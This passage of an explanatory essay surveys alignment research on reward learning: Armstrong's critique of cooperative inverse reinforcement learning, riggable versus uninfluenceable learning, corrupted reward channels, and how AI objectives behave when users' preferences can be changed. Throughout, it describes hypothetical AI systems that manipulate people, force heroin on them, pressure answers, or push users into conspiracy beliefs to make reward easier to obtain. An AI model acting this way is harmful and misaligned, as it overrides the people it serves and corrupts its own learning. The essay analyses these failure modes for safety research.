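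However, other splits predict exactly the same behaviour. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or hate tea and always choose what she likes least. Watching her order more tea can't show which is true. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that, in general, a person's reward function can't be deduced from her policy, even with a preference for simple explanations. The robot therefore needs what Armstrong calls normative assumptions, which have to come from somewhere other than behaviour. Designers might want the robot to recognise its own manipulative actions and discount whatever follows them, but Armstrong replies that if it could classify all of those actions correctly, there would be no problem to solve.

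In the 2020 post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, he calls the missing assumption a "bridging law", meaning a rule that connects what people do with what they want. A follow-up, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, gives an example. If someone orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, comes back for more and recommends it to her friends, she probably likes it. But if she owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks the dish himself, the same behaviour is only weak evidence that she does. The robot has to know which situation she is in before it can learn anything from her order.

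CIRL's bridging law is that the human knows her reward function and is noisily rational, and Armstrong considers both parts false. Saying instead that she has an imperfect impression of what she wants and is biased would be true, but it wouldn't specify how imperfect the impression is, which biases she has, or whether she still counts as the same human after brain surgery. To specify these, designers would need a joint prior over what people want and how they act on it. According to the impossibility result, these are essentially the assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour.

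CIRL's developers knew about this difficulty. A commenter on the 2016 post reported that Hadfield-Menell was planning work on robots that consider hypotheses about a person's reward and her psychology together. But a broader set of hypotheses brings its own risks. Armstrong imagines a robot that models the hypothalamus as the person and the rest of her brain as complicated noise. That model could fit her behaviour very well if the robot has enough freedom in describing the noise.

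### Rewards that depend on what the robot did

The alternative is to treat the human as rational both before and after the push. For this, designers have to let rewards depend on the whole history $h$ of the game. The robot can then consider the compound reward

$$R_C(h) = I(h)\,R_{\theta'}(h) + \big(1-I(h)\big)\,R_{\theta}(h)$$

Someone with this reward wants one thing if the robot manipulates her and another if it doesn't. Everything she does is now rational, and the robot is only updating its beliefs about a fixed fact. Armstrong accepts that the robot technically can't be accused of biasing what it learns.

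He still thinks the result is bad. The compound reward is the wrong description, since the human knows $\theta$. In practice, the robot also chooses her goal, because it will manipulate her whenever it expects $R_{\theta'}$ to be easier to satisfy than $R_\theta$. Even that comparison is arbitrary. Multiplying $R_{\theta'}$ by 100 in the formula would not change the human's best policy, so her behaviour would fit both versions equally well, but manipulating her would look 100 times as rewarding. The robot's prior determines which version it believes.

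A possible repair for this arbitrariness is to scale the two parts so that the robot expects the same from each and has no reason to prefer either. However, the robot would first have to recognise which rewards are compound, and they have no mathematical property that distinguishes them. Let $S$ be the mirror image of $R_C$, with the two parts swapped. Then $R_\theta$ equals $S$ if the robot manipulates her and $R_C$ if it doesn't, so the "basic" reward is now the compound one. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" raises the same problem in philosophy. Grue is a colour that is green until a certain date and blue afterwards, but someone who started with words like "grue" would need a date to define "green".

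A preference for simple rewards might help, but it could also make things worse. A person on heroin behaves much as if all she valued were stimulating her opioid receptors, and this is a much simpler theory than any accurate account of what she values.

### Heroin and strawberries

Heroin is the main example in the 2020 posts. Armstrong supposes that the robot has learned five facts about someone:

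- If it asks her now whether she wants heroin, she will normally say no.
- If it gives her heroin and then asks, she will normally say yes.
- Some ways of asking would get a yes from her even now.
- Some ways of asking would get a no from her even after the heroin.
- It is easier to get the unexpected yes than the unexpected no.

People reading this list would conclude that heroin is addictive and that the wording of a question matters. A robot that assumes she knows what she wants and answers almost rationally has to find a reward function that explains all five facts. The first two fit a reward function in which she dislikes heroin if asked first but likes it if someone forces it on her. If the robot believes this, its best plan is to force heroin on her without asking.

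Armstrong argues that careful reasoning makes this worse. A cruder system might have a rule against learning from what people say after being drugged. But a Bayesian robot with CIRL's human model has to explain the second fact as soon as it learns that fact, even if it has never seen anyone take heroin.

Forbidding the robot to change what people want would rule out some changes that most people accept. Suppose someone feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries, but the robot knows that they would become her favourite food if she tried them a few times. It talks her into trying them, and she comes to love them. Most people would find this acceptable, even though it has the same form as the earlier case, in which the person also says no beforehand and yes afterwards. Most people would also object to a robot that stopped her from ever acquiring a new taste. The difference between the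 two cases seems to lie in how the robot changes the person's mind, but a sufficiently powerful robot might be able to argue anyone into anything, and the distinction between arguing and forcing would then mean little. Armstrong concludes that the robot's assumptions have to include human judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Can the best policy rig its own learning?

Armstrong's critics accept that a robot could end up giving people heroin, but they deny that it would do so to influence what it learns. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued this in the comments on Armstrong's 2016 post. If the robot understands that forcing someone to speak changes what she says, it will discount her words. If it doesn't understand this, it won't expect force to change what she says, so it has no reason to use force. Christiano saw no case in between where the robot would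 benefit from manipulating people, and wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

The researcher Jessica Taylor gave a numerical example. A robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't. The robot assumes that the person reports their taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have taken any. Giving them heroin then has an expected value of $0.4\times5-0.6\times5=-1$, so the robot doesn't. It also predicts only a 44% chance that the person would say they like heroin after a dose. This prediction is wrong, but it gives the robot no reason to use the drug to get that answer.

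Taylor had to give the robot two contradictory models to produce the behaviour that worried Armstrong. The robot uses one to predict, correctly, that she will say yes after a dose, but uses the other to interpret that yes as if it were 80% reliable. With Taylor's numbers, the robot expects her yes to raise its probability that she likes heroin from 40% to 73%, so it values the dose at about +2.3. As far as Taylor knew, nobody had proposed this as a good way to learn human values.

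Armstrong answered that he had a consistent robot in mind. If the robot believes that people always act rationally, and it sees someone at gunpoint declare herself perfectly happy, it will conclude that she enjoys being threatened. It can explain what she says without a second model by assigning her a strange enough reward function.

Rohin Shah, who had worked on assistance games at Berkeley, gave the fullest version of the defence in the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*. He first described a system that would rig its learning. Its estimator updates a probability distribution over rewards, assuming that people are noisily rational, and at the end uses the final distribution to score everything that happened. Its actor has an accurate model of the world and tries to get the highest score. Shah agreed that the best actor would push the estimator towards rewards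 that are easy to satisfy, such as "the human loves heroin".

Shah illustrated the same flaw in his weekly Alignment Newsletter. Alice prefers apples to bananas, and the estimator infers that people like whatever fruit they eat. Apples are easier for the robot to grip, so it would score better if Alice liked apples. It throws away the bananas so that Alice can eat only apples, and the estimator concludes that she likes them. The conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it whatever she liked. Shah thought that most reward-learning systems at the time could fail like this if they were good enough at optimising.

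In an assistance game, the designer looks for a single policy with the highest expected reward under the prior, rather than training an actor against a fixed estimator. The best policy therefore has to both collect and use information well. Shah argued that such a policy must treat evidence as a Bayesian would, and so must obey conservation of expected evidence. Rigging breaks this rule, so it can't be optimal. For example, a robot that remembers throwing away the bananas learns nothing from seeing Alice eat an apple.

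This doesn't mean that the robot will behave well. Shah imagined finding the best policy for a game in which people are always noisily rational, then using it in the real world, where they aren't. The robot might give someone a little heroin to find out whether she likes it, decide from her reaction that she does, and "pump" her full of it. It would be disastrously wrong about what she wants, but it wouldn't be acting to influence its own conclusions.

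Armstrong found this distinction less reassuring. A robot that could predict her reaction would not need to run the test. It would know that she would ask for more, take this as proof that she likes heroin, and give it to her. Shah replied that the game has a fixed reward, so she can't dislike heroin at the start of an episode and like it by the end. If real people can change in this way, the robot's policy is no longer the best one, and it is unclear what the robot would do.

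According to Armstrong, calling a reward "fixed" rules out very little. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. This looks like a compound reward, but someone with the single, fixed aim of not being hungry would behave the same way. Similarly, an operation may be good for a patient only if she consents to it, so a robot trying to help her has a reason to talk her into consenting. This is a sensible reward for a person to have, but a robot that maximises it behaves much like one that rigs her answers.

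Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that the human in an assistance game is cooperating with the robot, so she would try to show it what she really wanted. Armstrong agreed that this makes CIRL slightly safer than plain inverse reinforcement learning, because she can tell the robot not to give her heroin. But a very capable robot would already know what she would say in every situation, so it would learn nothing from hearing her say it. The outcome would depend on how the robot interpreted the whole pattern of what she would say across those situations.

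### Where Armstrong and Shah agreed

Armstrong later added a note to his post saying that he had misunderstood Shah's point. By the end of the exchange, their positions were close:

- If the robot's prior and its updating concern facts that it truly can't influence, it can't rig what it learns.
- Some procedures look like this and are still riggable. Armstrong's example is a robot that starts with even odds on whether people want cake or death and then believes whatever the programmer says.
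- Writing down an assistance game doesn't make a robot safe. Shah claimed only that the best policy for a game won't rig learning relative to that game's prior.
- A robot that considers every possible reward function and assumes that people are rational would behave very strangely and would probably be unsafe.
- People sometimes acquire new preferences, and Shah said that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" this.

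They still differed in emphasis. Shah saw no reason to expect a bad prior to cause harm through rigging in particular, since a robot can go wrong in many other ways. Armstrong thought that compound rewards would keep producing the same behaviour, even if it was called something else. Which of them is right makes little difference to the person with the needle in her arm, but it matters to a designer, who would need to give a rigging robot a different objective and a mistaken one better assumptions about people.

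### When the robot misreads the human

Tom Everitt's 2017 post *cirl wireheading* describes a robot that gets stuck with a false belief even though its human supervisor behaves sensibly. There are two states, which can be pictured as rooms. In either room, the robot can stay, move to the other, or let its supervisor decide. She prefers the first room. The robot's sensors work there, but both of her possible actions have the same effect, so her choice reveals nothing. In the second room, the sensors are faulty, so when she acts to move the robot out, it sees her doing the opposite. The robot assumes that its sensors work unless it has evidence otherwise, so it decides that she prefers the second room and stays there for good.

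Everitt compares this to a reinforcement learner that finds a faulty state with a high reward reading and stays there. The outcome is similar, but the CIRL robot doesn't enter the second room to get a false reading, and it would leave if it knew about the fault. This supports Shah's view that misspecification causes the problem. A commenter suggested that a human who acts against her own preferences would make a better example. Everitt agreed that drugs or propaganda could be modelled similarly, but said he preferred an example that worked even with a rational human.

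The paper that followed, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), compares an agent that maximises the reward it observes with one that treats those observations only as evidence about the true reward. In some problems where neither can find out which states are corrupt, both do almost as badly as possible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ten risky states, each gets 0.9 less true reward per step in the long run than an agent that knows the true rewards.

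The same paper proposes letting the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. CIRL allows this, because a person's choice of where to go gives evidence about all the places she could have gone. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. With two corrupt states, observations from five states are enough, since at least three must be correct. Everitt's robot can compare the rooms from only one state, which is corrupt. A majority vote would not correct a bias that the human shows everywhere, because it only works for faults that depend on where the robot is. The paper says that an irrational human probably calls for different assumptions.

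### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and three researchers at DeepMind formalize the dispute over rigging in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They define a learning process $\rho$ as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the agent's complete history of actions and observations, $h_n$. This definition is so broad that even an agent that writes down its own reward function and obeys it counts as learning. They then ask what separates real learning from cases like this.

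A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Formally, there has to be a rule $\eta$, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's prior over environments.

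Being unriggable is a weaker property. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the reward functions that the agent might end up with after the history $h_n$, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the game, the expected value of $e_\rho(h_n)$ is the same whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h_n) \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

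Here $h_m$ is the history so far. The condition applies conservation of expected evidence to reward functions. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable, and the agent can push its learning towards a reward function that is easier to maximize.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one of their parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. Whether the child can rig the learning process depends on what the parents would say.

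| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with even odds on either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

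When the parents agree, there is a fact about the right career and the child can learn it by asking either of them, but when they are certain to disagree, the child determines the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

With all four combinations equally likely, the child can't raise the chance of hearing "banker". Even so, no fact about the family determines the right career. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, while one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. A suitable $\eta$ would have to make both the right career in the same family, which is impossible, so no such $\eta$ exists.

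An agent can still exploit an unriggable process, as a chess example shows. The agent will play white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap its goal for its opponent's without changing which side it plays. The probability that its goal will be "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will always make the swap, because deliberately losing at chess is much easier than winning. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah gives a more familiar example, in which a student talks her teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, so that every deadline suits her even though the overall mix stays the same.

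The main theorem shows that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined on a large enough set of environments, with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same optimal behaviour.

The converse offers limited reassurance, because the new process may involve peculiar rewards. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, the true reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's if both parents would say "banker". If both would say "doctor", the weights are swapped. If the parents would disagree, the true reward is an equal mixture of the two. After the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in a family that agrees on banking or in one that disagrees, and the average of those two rewards is exactly the banker's. So the child behaves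 as before, but is now formally discovering a fact. The same construction applies to the chess agent. An uninfluenceable process can therefore reproduce behaviour that most people would call manipulation, if its possible rewards are strange enough.

### What a riggable agent will give up

An agent with a riggable learning process can act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. Asking her yields $10-1=9$ and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking her wastes 1 whether the child wants to be a banker or a doctor. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls this sacrificing reward with certainty, and proves that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. For any riggable process, the reward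 functions can be reassigned so that the best policy does.

The paper also reports an experiment with agents trained in a small grid. An agent starts next to some money, which is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square away, and the mother is two squares away in the opposite direction. Every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that hasn't asked either parent gives equal weight to the two careers.

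They compared this standard agent with one that used their proposed remedy, which is to define the reward function by a counterfactual. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour, it can write its own and put that in the envelope. If it must maximise the function that would have been there had the agent never been switched on, replacing the function achieves nothing. In general, the designer chooses a default policy, and the correct reward function is the one the original learning process would have arrived at if the agent had followed that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the grid, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition.

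| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Value it expected | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
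| Both the same, with even odds | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knew what the mother would say, but it had to hear her say it before it could count itself a banker. More worryingly, in the second row the agent knew that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoided asking and kept its convenient uncertainty. In the third row, it asked the father because he was nearer, and it pursued the wrong career in the half of cases where the parents disagreed.

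These results come from a grid of twelve squares, so they illustrate the theorems but are little evidence of how often trained systems would behave this way. The counterfactual remedy also relies on the designer to choose a good default policy. In the grid, choosing the default meant deciding in advance that the mother was right. The designer also has to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. And the remedy conflicts with a common wish to let people correct the learning process as they go, since, according to the paper, any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

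### Three robots and a package

An assistance game is uninfluenceable by construction. Its environment includes the human and her $\theta$, which the game draws before the robot acts. So $\eta$ can assign probability 1 to the reward function $R_\theta$ in every environment where the human has that $\theta$. The formula for uninfluenceable learning then reduces to

$$P(R_\theta \mid h_n, \rho) = P(\theta \mid h_n, \xi)$$

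which is the robot's ordinary posterior. The theorem therefore confirms Shah's claim that rigging can't be optimal. But it holds for any set of possible rewards, including compound ones, and the delivery example from earlier shows how much that leaves open. As before, package A is worth 10 to someone who wants it, package B is worth 4 to someone who wants it, and the odds are even.

The robot in the original example knows that a forced answer tells it nothing, so it asks politely and expects 7.

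Another robot combines Shah's separate estimator, which treats every answer as true, with an actor that accounts for the fact that force works. It expects 10 from forcing her to say "A" and delivering A, but the true average is only 5. Its learning is riggable because force raises the probability that it will conclude "she wants A" from one half to 1. The counterfactual remedy would fix this by defining the right package as the one she would have named if asked politely, so forcing her would gain the robot nothing.

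The last robot is a proper Bayesian with a fixed prior, but its prior includes a compound reward alongside the ordinary ones. She may always want A, always want B, or want B unless someone pushes her to say "A", in which case she really wants A. If the compound reward has probability $c$ and she is still equally likely to want A or B without a push, then using force and delivering A is worth $5+10c$, which is more than 7 when $c$ is above 0.2.

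A robot that started with $c$ at 1% could pass this threshold quickly. Suppose it assumes that she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whether or not anyone is pushing her. It learns from old records that she said "B" when salespeople asked her politely and "A" when they pushed her. If she always wants the same package, one answer in each pair must be a mistake, so the pair has a probability of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. Under the compound reward, both answers are correct, so the pair has a probability of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the compound reward by nine. Its probability is 45% after two pairs and 88% after three. Forcing her is then worth about 9.4 to the robot, while leaving her alone is worth at most about 4.4.

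This robot passes every formal test, since its learning is uninfluenceable and obeys conservation of expected evidence. It uses force only because it believes she will be better off. If she actually wants B and only gives in to pressure, it delivers the wrong package every time.

The first robot would draw the right conclusion from the same records, because it ignores what she said under pressure and notices that she chose "B" whenever she was free to choose. It differs from the third robot in what it assumes about answers given under pressure, and we can't derive that assumption from any theorem about learning. Excluding all compound rewards would be too crude, because it would also exclude the preference of the patient who wants an operation only if she has agreed to it.

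Armstrong's objection is therefore best understood as a challenge to the assumption that real preferences fit the construction. If she already wants a particular package before the robot arrives, and pressure only changes what she says, a better human model would solve the problem. But if persuasion can change what she wants, as with the strawberries, no single $\theta$ describes her throughout. A robot that assumes a single $\theta$ must treat either her old preference or her new one as a mistake, or combine them into a compound reward. Learning to help such a person may also be harder in principle, since *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that there are fundamental limits when preferences respond to how the game is played.

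## Which of a person's preferences should count when the assistant can change them?

If an assistant causes someone who hates strawberries on Monday to love them by Friday, it could have tried to serve either preference. This choice doesn't arise in the 2016 model, which draws $\theta$ once and keeps it fixed. But people's preferences do change, and Russell, one of the model's creators, regards this as an open problem. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time.

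Russell finds it hard to explain how changes in a person's preferences can be rational, since they make her less likely to act later as she now wants to. Yet these changes are necessary, because newborn babies don't have the preferences of adults. Russell suspects that people acquire some of their preferences through something like inverse reinforcement learning, by absorbing preferences that would explain how those around them behave. He also warns that a machine could subtly alter someone's surroundings until she wanted things that were easier to provide, much as propaganda makes people easier to govern.

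In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell separates the philosophical problem of deciding for someone whose preferences change from the practical problem of ensuring that AI systems gain nothing by changing them. He counts both among the open problems for his approach. The essay repeats a principle from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. The principle doesn't specify which preferences count when they change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites the book as an example of supporters of preference-based alignment recognising this difficulty themselves.

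The argument against manipulation was that a robot gains nothing by changing a person's preferences, because the game still scores the robot by her original $\theta$. Once $\theta$ can change, scoring by the original $\theta$ is only one possible rule, and it has to be justified.

### A model in which θ moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare the possible rules. Two of the five authors, Russell and Anca Dragan, also wrote the 2016 paper. Their model is the dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

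$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta} \rangle$$

As before, $S$ contains the states of the world and $\Theta$ the possible values of $\theta$. $A$ contains only the AI's actions. The important change is that the transition function, $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, now determines the person's next $\theta$ as well as the next state of the world.

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can evaluate any step, including steps that happen while the person has a different $\theta$. For example, a sober person can have firm views about whether a friend should give her the car keys if she asks for them when she is drunk.

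Carroll and colleagues use $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she evaluates what the AI does. It can include her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. They also assume that the AI knows every $\theta$ she could come to have and how its actions would change her. The AI therefore has nothing left to learn, so problems in a DR-MDP can't result from a bad prior or a misread answer.

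A policy is optimal with respect to a particular $\theta$ if it maximises the total reward as that $\theta$ evaluates it:

$$\pi^*_\theta \in \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up reward. If some policy is optimal under every $\theta$ the person could come to have, the AI can follow it without choosing between her present and future preferences. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. An ordinary MDP is never ambiguous because it has only one $\theta$.

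### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions disagree about both actions:

| | Do nothing | Influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's evaluation | 10 | −100 |
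| Conspiracy theorist Bob's evaluation | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Conspiracy theorist Bob always wants it, even if he were to stop being one. Over three steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

| Policy | Natural Bob's total | Conspiracy theorist Bob's total | Total by his view at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
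| Always do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always influence | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The last column uses what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. This seems a reasonable way to measure how well someone's life is going, but it counts natural Bob's objection only once. The first step of influence scores -100 because he objects, and every later step scores 100 because he is by then delighted. Over $H$ steps, constant influence totals $100H-200$ and leaving him alone totals $10H$. Influence therefore loses by 20 when the horizon is two steps and wins at every longer horizon.

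Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to using this rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

### Why not keep the original preferences?

The obvious fix is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. If he starts out natural, each attempt to influence him subtracts 100 from the total. Enthusiasm he develops later doesn't offset this, so the AI doesn't try to influence him.

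The initial-reward rule is also the closest match to an assistance game. Carroll and colleagues put ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in the same group, provided that giving a demonstration doesn't change the person who gives it.

This approach works for Bob only if he starts in a good state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his reward function, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow returned to his natural state and wanted it to stop, the AI would ignore him and influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because he will ask to stay in the state the AI has kept him in. They also give the more ordinary example of a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The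 chatbot encourages these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A version of the video game *Overcooked* shows how using real-time reward and using initial reward can both fail with the same person. A player and a robot make soup, and the player enjoys a job more each time she does it. At first she cares only about the score and about delivering the finished soup. Each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so she would have more to enjoy if she loved handling onions. A robot using real-time reward would therefore block the plates until she gave up and started on the onions. A robot using initial reward would stop her from putting even one onion in a pot, to keep her from starting to enjoy it.

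One might expect a rule that ignores every later change of mind to cause lock-in. Less obviously, an AI that optimizes only for someone's initial preferences may have reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it.

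The best policy according to Derek's initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. Becoming a poet also changes his preferences, and from then on he evaluates his life at −10 per step. His unhappiness is a side effect, since the policy would score just as well by his initial preferences if he were a cheerful poet.

In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. This result gets a perfect score of 0 under his original preferences but −5 under his new ones, because he misses his new target and worries about it.

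These examples expose a gap in the argument that a fixed $\theta$ removes the reason to manipulate. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to change someone's preferences only if the change helps it to score, and the change in Derek's preferences doesn't. Carroll and colleagues use a broader test, comparing how the person's preferences develop under the AI's best policies with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. If every best policy alters that development, the objective leads to influence, whether or not the influence is useful to the AI. Scoring by the original $\theta$ stops the robot from gaining by making people easier to satisfy. But the robot may still change their preferences as a side effect, as with Derek, or as a means to something they originally wanted, as with the man and his water.

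### Eight ways to score a life

Real-time and initial reward are two of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. They use several more cases, in addition to Bob and Derek:

- A recommender system can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait appeals to her more at first, but afterwards she is disillusioned and gets less out of everything it recommends.
- Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.
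- Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI can talk Taylor into either career, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | A case where it works | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Leaves Derek alone | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist |
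| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Shows news instead of clickbait | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves natural Bob alone | Makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had at each step without the AI | Leaves natural Bob alone | Makes Derek a poet |
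| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves both Bob and Derek alone | Rules out therapy that would change how a patient thinks |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves natural Bob alone | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Leaves Bob alone if the designer chooses his natural preferences | Makes Derek a poet if the designer chooses his ambition |
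| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have, each with a veto | Helps Taylor choose a career | Never encourages Diana to exercise |

Final reward is appealing because people are often better judges of an experience once it is over, but it gives no weight to what they thought beforehand. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant has learned to maximise her satisfaction at the end, soothing her worries about her health may work better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would end up truly content with her fast food, even though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

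Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by judging the assistant by the preferences the person would have developed without it. A teenager's assistant would come to serve the adult she would have become anyway. This doesn't help Derek, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the assistant, so his natural preferences still favour pushing him. Constrained real-time reward protects him, but it bans every policy that would alter how his preferences develop, so a tutor or therapist that obeyed it could do very little.

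Privileged reward gives good results whenever the designer chooses the right preferences to privilege, so it mostly restates the problem of which preferences should count. Someone still has to decide to count natural Bob's preferences but not Derek's ambition.

ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, a condition that a policy meets if every $\theta$ the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

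$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of never doing anything. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any $\theta$ without making it worse for another. The rule never has to compare the strength of one self's feelings with another's. It also extends a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed for nudges, which is that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. An earlier test, from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, asked only for approval afterwards, and conspiracy theorist Bob would give that gladly.

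Doing nothing always passes the UD condition, and in many cases it is the only option that does. This is a good outcome for Bob, but it means that Diana's trainer never speaks, because she would reject every nudge when tired. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful action can pass, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

The vetoes are also awkward because they belong to every self the AI could bring about, including ones it never would. Suppose the AI could also persuade Taylor that all work is pointless. In despair, Taylor would then rather stay stuck. That possible self has a veto too, so the AI can no longer recommend either career. A more persuasive assistant could bring about more selves like this, so each of its actions would have to be acceptable to more of them.

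Three of the objectives also depend on what counts as doing nothing. Inaction is clear enough in Diana's case, but a social media feed has to show something. Researchers who study how feeds influence people have compared those feeds with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

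### Would a shorter horizon help?

Bob is safe from an AI that looks only two steps ahead, which suggests limiting how far ahead an AI can plan. Some earlier researchers recommended short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others gave examples where influencing a person increased the AI's reward within a single step, or where a longer horizon removed the incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues show that all of these researchers could be right, because changing the horizon has three separate effects.

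A longer horizon lets the AI discover slower forms of influence. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's politics, an AI trained over five can't learn to do it. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost at first, as it does with Bob. But some influence has drawbacks that appear only later, and an AI with a short horizon will miss them. Clickbait is the standard example, and YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid it.

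Their main theorem covers a person with two possible values of $\theta$, in a finite and predictable world where a single action can switch her permanently from her original $\theta$ to the other. If the AI can get more real-time reward per step, on average, after the switch than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. The AI loses reward only once by changing her, while the gain keeps growing. If changing her loses 1,000 units of reward and she is then easier to please by just 0.1 per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 10,000 steps. The condition is easy to meet, because two versions of a person are unlikely to be exactly equally easy to please.

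Influence can also pay over middling horizons only. In a constructed example, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing her costs 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward falling by 1 each time until it becomes a loss. The totals cross twice:

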